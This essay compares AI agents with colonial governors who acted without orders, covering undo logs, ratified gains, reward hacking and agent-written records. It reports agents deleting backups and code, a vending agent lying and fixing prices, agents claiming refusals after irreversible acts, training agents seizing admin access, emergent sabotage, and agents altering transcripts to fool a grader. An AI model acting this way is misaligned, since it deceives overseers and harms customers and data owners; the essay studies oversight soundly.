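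A *snapshot* is a copy of everything at one moment, and an *undo log* is a running record of changes, detailed enough to reverse them or to rebuild the data up to just before a mistake. Restoring last night's snapshot loses today's work, but a log can recover it.

Kaya and colleagues tested how much this helps. They had six small language models work as agents on nine database systems and gave them tasks that invited mistakes, such as freeing disk space in a hurry. Cassandra takes a snapshot by default before anyone empties or removes a table, and in its 432 trials no protected records were permanently lost. On MySQL and SQLite with default settings, 15% of trials ended in permanent loss. The figure for MySQL is probably too high, because the researchers had cleared the log that might have been used to rebuild the data.

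They also ran a set of typical mistakes by script, without any model. Restoring the minimum backup that each vendor recommends undid every loss of protected records on the four systems tested. But on MySQL and its relative MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restoration, leaving someone with access they should not have had.

The researchers restored the data within seconds or minutes of the mistake, before anyone else could have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi looked at what happens when the restore comes later. In one experiment, an agent changed a file, a colleague added to it, and the principal then restored the saved copy, which removed both the agent's change and the colleague's work. A more careful method, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the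 edits overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved. As with the settlers, each later change by someone else makes it harder to go back.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only better tools, not a better model, can make an agent's actions easier to undo, for instance tools with a built-in way to cancel what they do. That is right once the agent has acted, but a better model might avoid the mistake in the first place.

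Some agents are more cautious when an act is final. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated its tests on 13 agents with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. Under one set of conditions, four of the agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. This is sensible, but a principal who makes acts easier to undo may also get more acts that need undoing. Most of the agents that acted usually did not tell the user about the problem. When the action was irreversible, one model often mentioned that the request could have meant something else, but only after it had made the cancellation. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, found a pattern in which agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused.

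### When small acts add up

All these methods treat acts one at a time, but a series of acts can be irreversible even if each act could be undone on its own. Suppose a company has three copies of its customer list. An agent short of disk space deletes one copy, then another the next day, and neither deletion does harm because at least one copy remains. The third deletion looks just like the first two, but it destroys the list.

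Something close to this happened in the tests by Kaya and colleagues. In 215 of the 392 trials with losses, the agents deleted only a backup copy of the orders table. The business would not have noticed that day, but without the backup it might have been unable to undo its next mistake with the orders.

Agents can also drift into large changes through steps that each seem reasonable. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent looking for an old email. Its search fails, so it repairs its own script, installs a missing component, causes a conflict, and eventually decides to reinstall the whole system. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes a real case in which a coding assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 that did not work. Any single edit would have been easy to undo when it was made, but after eight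 hours somebody had to work out which edits depended on which.

The number of acts matters even if almost all of them are safe. *Revisable by Design* defines a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its actions that the agent can undo exactly or that change nothing. In a run of *n* actions, the expected number that leave some unavoidable cost is at least (1 − ρ) × *n*. If ρ is 0.98, a run of 50 actions will contain about one such action, and a run of 5,000 about a hundred. An agent that takes more actions between reviews therefore leaves its principal with more that she cannot undo, even if it is no more careless than before.

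## Why do principals keep gains they never authorised?

Principals also keep gains they could still give back, as British ministers did with Sindh. A government that receives a new province, or a company that finds an unexpected profit in its accounts, has a reason to let the unauthorised act stand, whereas the owner of a deleted database wants the data restored.

### Conquests without orders

*Push and Pull on the Periphery* (Anderson, 2022) found that agents far from the capital, acting without permission, had started nearly a quarter of the great-power expansions it studied. Anderson's later book, *Inadvertent Expansion*, describes the data, which cover 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign land by force or pressure. The land had to be inhabited or claimed by someone else, the power had to intend to keep it, and the attempt had to succeed.

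For each case, Anderson looked for the person who gave the order. He counted an expansion as unauthorised if one primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that no leader in the capital had approved it beforehand. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22%) were unauthorised. They range from Florida in 1818 to Manchuria in 1932.

Where the territory had a telegraph station, 8% of expansions were unauthorised, compared with 38% where it had none. Risky expansions were also less often unauthorised than others, at 9% compared with 32%. Anderson calls an expansion risky if, for example, it touched the land, border or ally of another great power, or took land from a strong regional state.

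Telegraph lines reached nearby places first and spread over time, so these gaps might reflect distance or date. Anderson therefore ran a regression that held both constant. It also controlled for whether a wider war was going on, whether the expanding state used force or diplomacy, and that state's administrative capacity, form of government and relative strength. An expansion was still 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorised if the territory had a telegraph station, and 14 points less likely if it was risky. No other factor was statistically significant. The telegraph result held up in every further check. The risk result was no longer significant when Anderson controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases took place.

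The main weakness of the data is that it leaves out failed attempts. If a captain seized a valley and the capital quietly told him to give it back, historians may never have heard of it. So the 22% is the share of successful expansions that began without orders, and nobody knows what share of unauthorised gains the capitals kept. The gap also makes the telegraph result harder to interpret. Agents within reach of a telegraph may have disobeyed less, or they may have disobeyed as often and been ordered to withdraw before their conquest could enter the data.

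The problem seems to have persisted after the telegraph. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee that include failed conquests as well as successful ones. In about one in five attempts since 1950, soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors.

### Three reasons to keep, and one to give back

In Anderson's theory, an unauthorised conquest puts three pressures on the leaders at home.

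Once a province has been conquered, the cost of conquering it is *sunk*, meaning that nobody can recover it. Suppose a province is worth £12,000 to London, and it costs £10,000 to conquer and £5,000 to govern. If the governor had asked first, London would have refused, because the total cost of £15,000 is more than the province is worth. After the conquest, keeping the province costs only another £5,000 and brings in £12,000, so it is rational for London to keep something it would never have agreed to conquer. Leaders can also keep a province that isn't worth even the £5,000, because leaving would seem to waste the lives already lost.

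Domestic politics also pushes principals to keep unauthorised gains. Newspapers, the opposition and powerful friends tend to side with their countrymen abroad, whoever started the trouble. Agents took advantage of this. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would find it harder to abandon them.

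Leaders also keep unauthorised gains for reasons of prestige, because they fear that a withdrawal will look weak. When Tsar Nicholas I heard that an explorer had annexed the Amur basin without permission, he said that where the Russian flag had once gone up it must never come down.

Anderson argues that when governments resist these pressures, it is most often because they fear economic isolation, war with a regional power or a crisis with another great power. A government that learns of a conquest from a letter has had no chance to choose the moment or prepare for the consequences, so it is less willing to take the risk than one that planned the conquest itself. Anderson allows for other reasons too. For example, the United States turned down Hawaii in 1893 mainly because the new president, Grover Cleveland, did not want it.

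### Tashkent and Ili

Two Russian cases from the same region, six years apart, let one test the theory with many of the same people in charge.

In June 1865 General Mikhail Cherniaev took Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia, with 1,950 men. As *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts, the war minister had written in February that Cherniaev should take no action without specific orders, and the foreign minister had written that the government did not want the city inside the empire. A reply from St Petersburg took at least two months to reach the front. Both ministers first thought Cherniaev should eventually withdraw. Then the Emir of Bukhara, a neighbouring ruler, demanded that he withdraw, and they decided Russia could not bow to the Emir. Britain barely reacted. Russia formally annexed Tashkent in August 1866.

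In 1871 Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor-general in Tashkent, sent troops into the Ili valley in western China, although the Russian government had rejected the idea the year before. His general declared the valley Russian "in perpetuity". The government instead promised to return it once China had put down a rebellion in the surrounding region, and China had done so by 1878.

Then a Chinese agent also exceeded his orders. Beijing's negotiator signed a treaty that gave Russia the most strategic part of the valley and five million roubles. Beijing refused to ratify it, sentenced him to death and prepared for war. The Russians had about 5,000 soldiers in the area, believed that China had as many as 180,000, and had just fought an expensive war against the Ottoman Empire. In February 1881 they agreed to return Ili, except for a small strip, in exchange for nine million roubles. China recovered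 the valley the next year, almost eleven years after Kaufman's troops marched in.

All three pressures were at least as strong over Ili as over Tashkent. Both conquests had been cheap, but nine years of occupying Ili had added Russian businesses and property that would be costly to abandon. The acting foreign minister, Nikolay Giers, worried repeatedly about what the newspapers would print. Russian officials wrote about dignity and prestige in much the same words as in 1865. Yet Russia kept Tashkent and gave up Ili, so the pressures explain why governments hesitate better than they explain which gains governments return. The difference was that in Ili, Russia faced an opponent able and willing to fight. In terms of the reversal window, Ili became harder to give back every year, but even harder to keep.

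A single pair of cases cannot prove the theory, and the historian Alexander Morrison disputes the Tashkent case. In *'Nechto Eroticheskoe', 'Courir après l'ombre'?*, he argues that St Petersburg had at least tacitly authorised the attack on the city. The War Ministry and the governors of Orenburg, the frontier province that oversaw the advance, had wanted Tashkent since the late 1850s. In 1865 the governor of Orenburg told Cherniaev to help turn it into a Russian vassal, independent of the state that held it. Morrison finds it hard to see how Cherniaev could have done that without first taking the city.

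If Morrison is right, Russia kept Tashkent partly because important people had wanted it all along. His argument also makes the 22% less certain. Anderson suspects the true share is higher, because leaders hide it when they lose control. But Morrison points out that statesmen who wanted the land could conveniently blame a disobedient general. Both surely happened, and a historian who has only the official letters may struggle to tell them apart.

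### Fast news in Manchuria

Ten of Anderson's 55 unauthorised expansions happened in places with a telegraph station. In the best known, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a section of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria at 10:20 on the evening of 18 September 1931, blamed Chinese troops, and used the explosion as a pretext to invade. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, the cabinet in Tokyo met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. Its order went out at six that evening, less than twenty hours after the explosion. The army ignored it and had conquered Manchuria by February.

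The cabinet even had a warning. On 15 September the consul in Mukden, near the site of the planned explosion, telegraphed that the army seemed about to act, and Tokyo sent a general to stop it. An accomplice at army headquarters also used the telegraph, to tell the plotters that the general was coming, and they brought the attack forward by nine days. On the evening he arrived, they took him to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out.

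The cabinet in Tokyo could not make the army obey. By law the army answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, and the army minister could bring the government down by resigning. The public backed the invasion. The cabinet fell in December 1931, and its party lost 127 seats in the election of February 1932. Other countries did little, so the risk that had worried the cabinet faded. The two chief plotters rose to high rank. Inukai Tsuyoshi, who became prime minister during the invasion, wrote in February that officers might come to expect approval afterwards for whatever they did together, and in May officers murdered him.

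### A share of the revenue

Anderson's three pressures do not include regular income, which can affect principals at every level at once. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, had negotiated the grant locally and expected it to leave about £1.65 million a year after expenses.

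London heard the news in 1766. The Directors accepted the grant, and the shareholders raised their dividend from 6% to 10%. Ministers considered claiming the new revenues for the Crown, but in 1767 they let the Company keep the territory in return for £400,000 a year, about a quarter of the surplus Clive expected. Parliament had just cut the land tax, reducing the Treasury's revenue by around £500,000 a year, so ministers welcomed the money.

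After that, any minister who thought a trading company should not govern Bengal also had to say where else the £400,000 would come from. The payment began as a way for the state to control the Company's windfall, and it gave the state a stake in the conquest. Clive's forecast was much too high. Military spending ate into the revenue, a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770, and by 1773 the Company needed a government loan of £1.4 million. The state was now a creditor, so it was no keener to give Bengal up.

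### What the law requires for ratification

Companies face the same choice when an employee makes an unauthorised deal. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars, set out the legal rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Suppose a clerk with no authority to buy furniture orders a thousand chairs in the company's name. The company can refuse them, but if it knows what the clerk did and sells the chairs anyway, it has ratified the order and must pay as if it had given permission from the start. It doesn't need to sign anything, because keeping the benefit can count as consent.

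A principal who did not know the material facts is not bound by its acceptance. But if it knew that it lacked the facts and accepted anyway, it is bound. This exception matters a great deal for a distant overseer. A principal also cannot accept only the favourable part of a transaction, so a company that keeps the chairs also takes on the clerk's promise to pay for them.

Governments have used the same doctrine. In 1840 Joseph Denman, a British naval officer, burned slave traders' buildings at Gallinas in West Africa and freed the people held there. He had no orders to destroy a Spanish subject's property, and one of the traders, Buron, sued him. In *Buron v Denman* (1848), an English court ruled against Buron because the government had approved Denman's conduct afterwards, and the court treated that approval as equal to an order given in advance. Part of the difficulty is that principals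 sometimes ratify an act because it was right, and few people today would wish that Buron had won.

The *Restatement* says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so a company answers for its software under other rules. The test of knowledge is still worth applying to a company that has profited from software, by asking what it knew when it took the money.

### Profits that nobody ordered

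Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the office vending machine, also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. In the second edition, an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model.

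The logs showed some of its methods. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to agree on prices.

Nobody had told the model to lie or fix prices, but its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, which comes close to inviting both. The model also showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation. The average does not show how much of the extra money came from the lies, since a better model would probably also have earned more by honest means.

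Pricing software gives cleaner evidence because its instructions are less open to dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had two simple learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. In each round, each program received the previous round's prices and chose one of 15 prices, learning by trial and error which choices earned it the most profit. The programs could not send each other messages. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per round, while sellers acting as a single monopoly would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each.

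The economists measured collusion with a ratio:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.85, each earns about 0.32. They had also learned to keep prices up. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then climbed back to the old level.

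This took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be too slow for most real markets. Language models are faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices, telling it to seek long-run profit without mentioning collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. Outside the laboratory, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, inferring from price data which ones had adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, margins rose only where both appeared to have adopted it, which is consistent with collusion.

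The owner of such a program sees a better margin, much as an empire saw a province that paid for itself, and may know nothing else. The harm falls on customers, who do not report to the owner.

### How training ratifies a shortcut

A company can also ratify an AI agent's conduct without deciding to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader checks only the result, it rewards a forbidden shortcut as much as honest work.

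A simplified form of training shows how quickly this can compound. Suppose that in each round the model learns to imitate only its successful attempts, and that at first it takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts. If the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and honest work 30%, each round triples the odds of a shortcut. The share of attempts that use it rises from 1% to about 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71% over five rounds. Real training uses more complicated updates, but they also favour the shortcut.

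OpenAI found cases of this when it reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the original, and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It gave itself administrator access, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

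Cheating rose over the training runs that led to these models, and probing of the computer systems around the task also rose over part of one run. The review doesn't isolate how much of the rise came from the rewarded shortcuts. But one would expect a rise if they contributed, and OpenAI accepts that the rewards can reinforce such behaviour.

Tasks with no honest solution make the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among these 198. ExploitGym was used for testing, not training, but broken tools and faulty set-ups make some training tasks impossible too. If honest attempts at a task never succeed, the only successes that training can reward are shortcuts. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the shortcuts it has seen. It also says that acceptable shortcuts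 are hard to separate from unacceptable ones, because people often want a model to find a clever shortcut.

In law a principal has to know what it is accepting, but in training a reward given in ignorance changes the model as much as one given on purpose. The reward also affects every copy of the model, because they all run on the numbers that training alters, whereas Cherniaev's medal could encourage other officers only if they heard about it.

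A model may learn more than the particular shortcut it was rewarded for. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and when the researchers later asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. When they instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This resembles Inukai's fear about the army, and it suggests that much of the damage comes from rewarding an act while forbidding it. The researchers set out to produce cheating, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

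### A proof of uncertain origin

Sometimes a company cannot find out how its agents came by a gain. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He says he was told that the model had not looked up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training.

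*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its researchers and agents had not accessed the mathematicians' private data. OpenAI could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models. Some accounts go further and have OpenAI admitting that the proof may rest on the pair's private work. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denies any ties to the other research. OpenAI also says that it began only on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two such problems had been solved, and that the agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started.

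There is no evidence that the drafts shaped the proof. But removing a name from a draft does not remove the idea in it, so OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether they did. The *Restatement* would not excuse a principal in this position, who knows it lacks the facts and accepts the benefit anyway. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown there was anything wrongful to ratify.

### Taking the gain away

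If principals keep unauthorised gains because the gains are valuable, one remedy is to take them away. *Disgorgement* is a court order to hand over a profit, even if nobody suffered a matching loss. In agency law the money usually goes from the agent to the principal. A British army sergeant in Egypt earned about £20,000 by riding in uniform on smugglers' lorries so that the police would not search them. In *Reading v Attorney-General* (1951) the House of Lords let the Crown keep the money. Such a ruling deters agents, but it left the Crown richer than if the sergeant had obeyed the rules. An AI agent has no money of its own, and the company it works for already holds the profit, so someone outside the company has to take it.

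In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures, as well as pictures it should no longer have held. If it had deleted only the pictures, it would have kept the face recognition technology it had used them to develop.

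The objection to deletion is that it destroys something useful. A model trained partly on misused data may also help doctors, and deleting it doesn't give anyone their privacy back. The objection is stronger for a proof, because mathematicians cannot forget it. Deletion can also fail to remove the gain if the company has already used the model to train another one. OpenAI faced this problem after the Hugging Face break-in, when it shut down the model involved and had to stop work on its descendants too.

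For a principal that judges each case separately, keeping the gain is nearly always the better choice. In the earlier example, London was £7,000 better off keeping the province than returning it. But suppose that keeping it raises the chance that each of ten other governors will start an adventure by 10 percentage points, and that each adventure leaves London £10,000 worse off. The expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × £10,000, or £10,000, so London should give the province back. But the £7,000 arrives now, while the loss is a guess about what other governors will do and may fall on the next government.

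Courts have taken an agent's unauthorised profit without undoing the work that produced it. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor had used information he gained while acting for a family trust to buy into a company and turn it round, which made money for both him and the trust. Although he had acted honestly, the House of Lords made him hand over his profit, with a generous allowance for his labour and skill. A similar order against an AI company might leave a useful model running and send its income to the people whose data the company had misused.

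When engineers find that a model in training has taken a forbidden shortcut, they can keep the working program or proof but give the attempt no reward, so that the model does not learn to repeat it. Governments never quite managed to keep the gain without rewarding the disobedience. The Russian government tried when it kept Tashkent and recalled Cherniaev, but the Tsar embraced him on his return, and in 1882 he went back as governor-general. Withholding a reward works only if someone notices the shortcut before the training step, and OpenAI found many shortcuts in its own training months later. By then it faced the same choice those governments had, whether to give up a gain, because the model had become valuable.

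## Who writes the record that the overseer reads?

A principal needs to know what the agent did before deciding whether to undo an act, keep a gain or withhold a reward. The agent has usually written most of the account.

### The council's own minutes

The East India Company's councils in India kept a running record, known as *consultations*, of their business. Clerks entered each decision, copied in the letters and the members' written opinions, and sent copies to London. A member who disagreed could enter a dissent, which was also sent. The record worked as a check only if the discussion came before the act, because the minutes would then show London what the governor had known and whether anyone had warned him.

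Richard Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, often acted before London had approved. *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (Chandra, 1932) describes how the Directors lost patience with his wars, his spending and his contempt for them. In April 1805 they drew up a long condemnation, Draft No. 128. Their complaints included that Wellesley had withheld important information from London and that there were "very great irregularities and defects" in the records.

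The Directors then gathered papers to support these charges. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the collection, *Administration of Marquis Wellesley, with other political and administrative papers*, lists minutes that Wellesley entered while absent from Council, which officials had sometimes acted on before they were entered. It also lists letters that governments in India exchanged without involving their councils. Even if all the minutes were accurate, colleagues had no chance to object to those entered after the act, and a reader in London would have had to compare dates to notice the late entries.

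The Directors were not neutral, and the Board of Control cancelled their draft. The Board had approved some of the measures that the Directors wanted to condemn. The Board's version left out the wars but kept much of the complaint about procedure. In it, the Board reminded the Governor-General to act with his Council, to show the Council the answers he received from Indian states, and to send reports home often. The Board had usually protected Wellesley, so its agreement on these points is better evidence than the Directors' anger. Wellesley had resigned before the letter reached India.

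### Choosing the reader

An agent with several principals can also decide which of them learns what. Under Wellesley, almost all political correspondence, and even some about finance, went through the Secret Committee, a small group of Directors who passed confidential letters between the Board and India. Under earlier governors-general, the Directors had commented on political events by replying to letters about them, but now they had few such letters to answer.

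Wellesley used private letters in much the same way. In 1799 he told Henry Dundas, the Board's President, that he planned a college in Calcutta for the Company's young officials. He did not write to the Directors about it, and founded the college the next year. When they ordered him to close it, he sent their Chairman a very long defence of its merits. In a separate letter to the Board's new President, he threatened to resign.

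Information also travelled from the overseers to the agent. In 1802 the Directors drafted an order to remove Wellesley's brother from a post in northern India. The Board stopped it, and Lord Castlereagh, by then its President, privately sent Wellesley both the Directors' criticism of him and the Board's answer. Wellesley could now see that one of his overseers was blocking the other.

Sometimes nobody had settled who should get a copy of a dispatch. Qatar Digital Library's *Copy of a Letter from John Meheux* summarises a letter of January 1812 in which the Board asked for an explanation from Sir Harford Jones, a former envoy to Persia. Jones had told the government in India that he had no instructions to forward his dispatches to the Secret Committee, a claim that may have been true but was also convenient for him.

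A genuine document can mislead when it is read without related documents. In 1801 Wellesley pressed the ruler of Oudh, a kingdom in northern India, into ceding much of his territory. The Board approved the treaty, and the Secret Committee had to forward the approval. The Committee's Chairman stated that he was doing so only as a formality, and recorded his dissent. According to Hansard, a member of the House of Commons complained in 1806 that an earlier debate had left the impression that the Directors approved of what had happened in Oudh. The House had ordered a paper in which the Secret Committee expressed approval. Anyone who read such a paper without the Chairman's dissent would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

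### People who could contradict the governor

London did not have to rely on governors alone, but everyone else who wrote or came home also wanted something.

Council members were best placed to give London a second account, because they attended the meetings. When Parliament created the post of Governor-General in 1773, it also appointed four councillors, partly to keep him in check. One of them, Philip Francis, quarrelled for years with the first Governor-General, Warren Hastings, so London had a critic's version of events to compare with Hastings's own. But a critic who objects to nearly everything gives an overseer little help in identifying the acts that deserve objection. Under Wellesley, London had the opposite problem. The Directors complained that he had absorbed all the Council's powers, and colleagues he did not consult had less to dissent from.

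Private letters could reach people below the governor. In 1804 Charles Grant, the Directors' Deputy Chairman, wrote to the Governor of Bombay and to a member of the Council at Calcutta to condemn Wellesley's war against the Marathas, a group of powerful states in western and central India. Gossip also reached England. Hastings, by then retired there, wrote to friends in Bengal that Wellesley had mocked the Company at his own table and that "the words have been carried home". The Directors thus learned what Wellesley thought of them, but not whether his treaties were sound.

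Company servants who returned to England knew how officials in India made money and which parts of a report to doubt. Many of them also bought Company stock. By 1783 men back from India made up a large part of the shareholders, and Chandra argues that this could help them escape punishment for their past conduct. Although they had good reason to expose a rival, they had less reason to explain a practice that had made them rich too.

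The Company's representatives at Indian courts, called Residents, relied on Indian secretaries, or *munshis*, who knew the language and manners of the court. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (2019) describes this reliance and the worries about transparency it caused within the Company. In 1799 one munshi passed on a warning from a friend in a rival state's service that two Maratha leaders were planning to attack Hyderabad and ally themselves with Tipu Sultan of Mysore, the Company's enemy. A munshi could hear things that no British official would. He was less useful as a check on his own Resident, because he owed the Resident his position, and he was usually the one who suffered when things went wrong.

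Petitioners were outside this hierarchy, though officials could add comments to their petitions. A petition of 1813 to the Madras government ended up in the Board of Control's files with observations by an official, John Munro. London also had to be wary of the petitioners. Private creditors of the Nawab of the Carnatic, a ruler in southern India, presented claims worth £20.4 million after the Company took over his country. In 1814 the commissioners who examined the claims accepted only about a twentieth.

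Wellesley, the Governor-General, had begun censoring the Calcutta newspapers in 1799, so they could not freely publish another version of events. The papers on the Maratha war that the House of Commons had printed in 1804 included his own narrative of it. British readers could now study the war in detail, but largely from his point of view.

### Surat, Batavia and Amsterdam

The Dutch East India Company had a longer chain of reports. The director of its trading post at Surat, in western India, answered to the Governor-General and Council at Batavia, now Jakarta. The Governor-General and Council answered to the company's central board in Amsterdam, the Gentlemen XVII. *Infromation Management Across a Dispersed Geography* (Fassotte, 2022) compares the letters sent between the three places from 1647 to 1650.

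Surat and Batavia could exchange several letters a year, but Amsterdam was much further away. Batavia wrote to Amsterdam in December 1645, Amsterdam replied in August 1646, and Batavia could not answer that reply until April 1647.

The reports on trade were reliable. In 1647 Arent Barentsz, the director at Surat, warned that drought had made indigo, a blue dye, scarce, expensive and poor. Batavia sent him recent auction prices from Europe so that he could judge what to pay. The next year his stand-in decided not to buy any. Everyone in the chain gained from knowing the right price, so nobody had much reason to conceal it. Barentsz was less forthcoming about who was responsible for missing goods. He sometimes reported them without being asked, but he always blamed someone else.

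Batavia's letters were much worse on private trade. In 1646 the Gentlemen XVII complained that a whole shipload of goods had come back on their employees' private account, and that the Governor-General, Cornelis van der Lijn, must have known. Van der Lijn and his Council denied it, blamed dishonest informants and later asked for names, but left awkward questions unanswered. About sixteen months passed between one letter from Batavia and the next reply, so each unanswered question delayed Amsterdam by more than a year.

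Amsterdam got better evidence from its employees' money. Officers were returning richer than governors-general used to, and employees were sending large sums home by bill of exchange, a written order to pay someone in another place. Pieter Sterthemius, a merchant who had worked under Barentsz, later sent over 50,000 guilders this way. A director earned 200 guilders a month and would have needed almost 21 years to save that much, even if he spent nothing. The bills were hard to leave out of the record because their owners could be paid only if Amsterdam saw them.

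The free citizens of Batavia also complained to Amsterdam that Chinese merchants got better terms than they did. The Chinese merchants had in fact paid van der Lijn for their privileges, though the citizens competed with them and might have complained even if they had been treated fairly.

Van der Lijn was much more open about war. Amsterdam had repeatedly forbidden him to blockade Surat without its consent. In August 1648 he and his Council ordered Barentsz to do it anyway, and the following January they copied long passages of the order into their report to Amsterdam. They evidently thought they could defend a war but not private trade. Fassotte suggests another reason, that van der Lijn knew Amsterdam would find out.

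Amsterdam had been hearing about the plan directly from Barentsz, who also wrote to Batavia. The quarrel had begun partly over a deserter whom the local governor was protecting. Barentsz had told Batavia that only force would get the man back. In January 1647 he assured Amsterdam that he had meant this as a figure of speech, and that he was surprised Batavia was considering war.

Barentsz's direct letters gave Amsterdam a truer idea of what Batavia intended, but they arrived late. Amsterdam answered his letter of January 1648 in March 1649, seven months after Batavia had ordered the blockade. By then Barentsz had been to Surat, decided that he was too late to catch the ships, and left without carrying out the order. He had served for more than twenty years and desperately wanted to go home, which a war would have made harder. His warnings may still have been right, but Amsterdam could not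 easily separate his judgment from his wish to leave.

Rival companies watched one another too. In 1647, the Dutch at an outpost near Goa, the Portuguese capital in Asia, reported that four Portuguese warships had arrived. The report was useful to Batavia but not to Lisbon, because a rival's informants report to their own superiors.

Amsterdam told Batavia to appoint a commissioner to examine the books of several trading posts. Batavia chose Barentsz and gave him the job together with his orders for the blockade. One of the posts was Surat, which he had been running until a few months before.

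### Transcripts that agents altered

An AI agent's *transcript* is the log of a single run, with the agent's actions, their results and usually the model's written reasoning. The surrounding software normally records the actions, so a transcript ought to be more independent than a governor's minutes. It stops being independent if the agent can interfere with the software.

Some agents altered their own transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96, or about 7%, differed in places from what the agent had done. These alterations were all small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators looked for larger or subtler ones and found none, but they could not rule them out because a good forgery is harder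 to find, so the 7% is a minimum. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated grader, not a person. They shaped their transcripts because they expected the grader to read them for signs of cheating, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check.

The investigators could also compare the transcripts with a second record, the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, and estimated that they had transcripts of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The agents wrote these messages for one another, not for a grader. Comparing the two records is a little like reading Barentsz's letters to Batavia beside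 his letters to Amsterdam, because a false story has to agree with an account meant for someone else.

The agents made much less effort to disguise their reasoning. They wrote openly about deceiving the grader and acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Their thoughts were logged, and the investigators relied heavily on them.

This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct, but it comes from agents that may not have expected anyone to read it. Models that learn to expect a reader might write more carefully. Reasoning that admits to cheating is also safer to trust than reasoning that looks harmless.

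Reports can also fail without any tampering. In the tests in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, agents that went ahead despite a problem usually did not mention it to the user. The AI agents that helped the METR investigators analyse the transcripts had a similar weakness. They wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. An overseer who reads only the summary misses the same facts whether the agent hid them or failed to see that they mattered.

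### What the company lets outsiders see

The public learns about AI agents mostly from the companies that run them, so readers have to check an outside investigation for the same problems as a governor's report.

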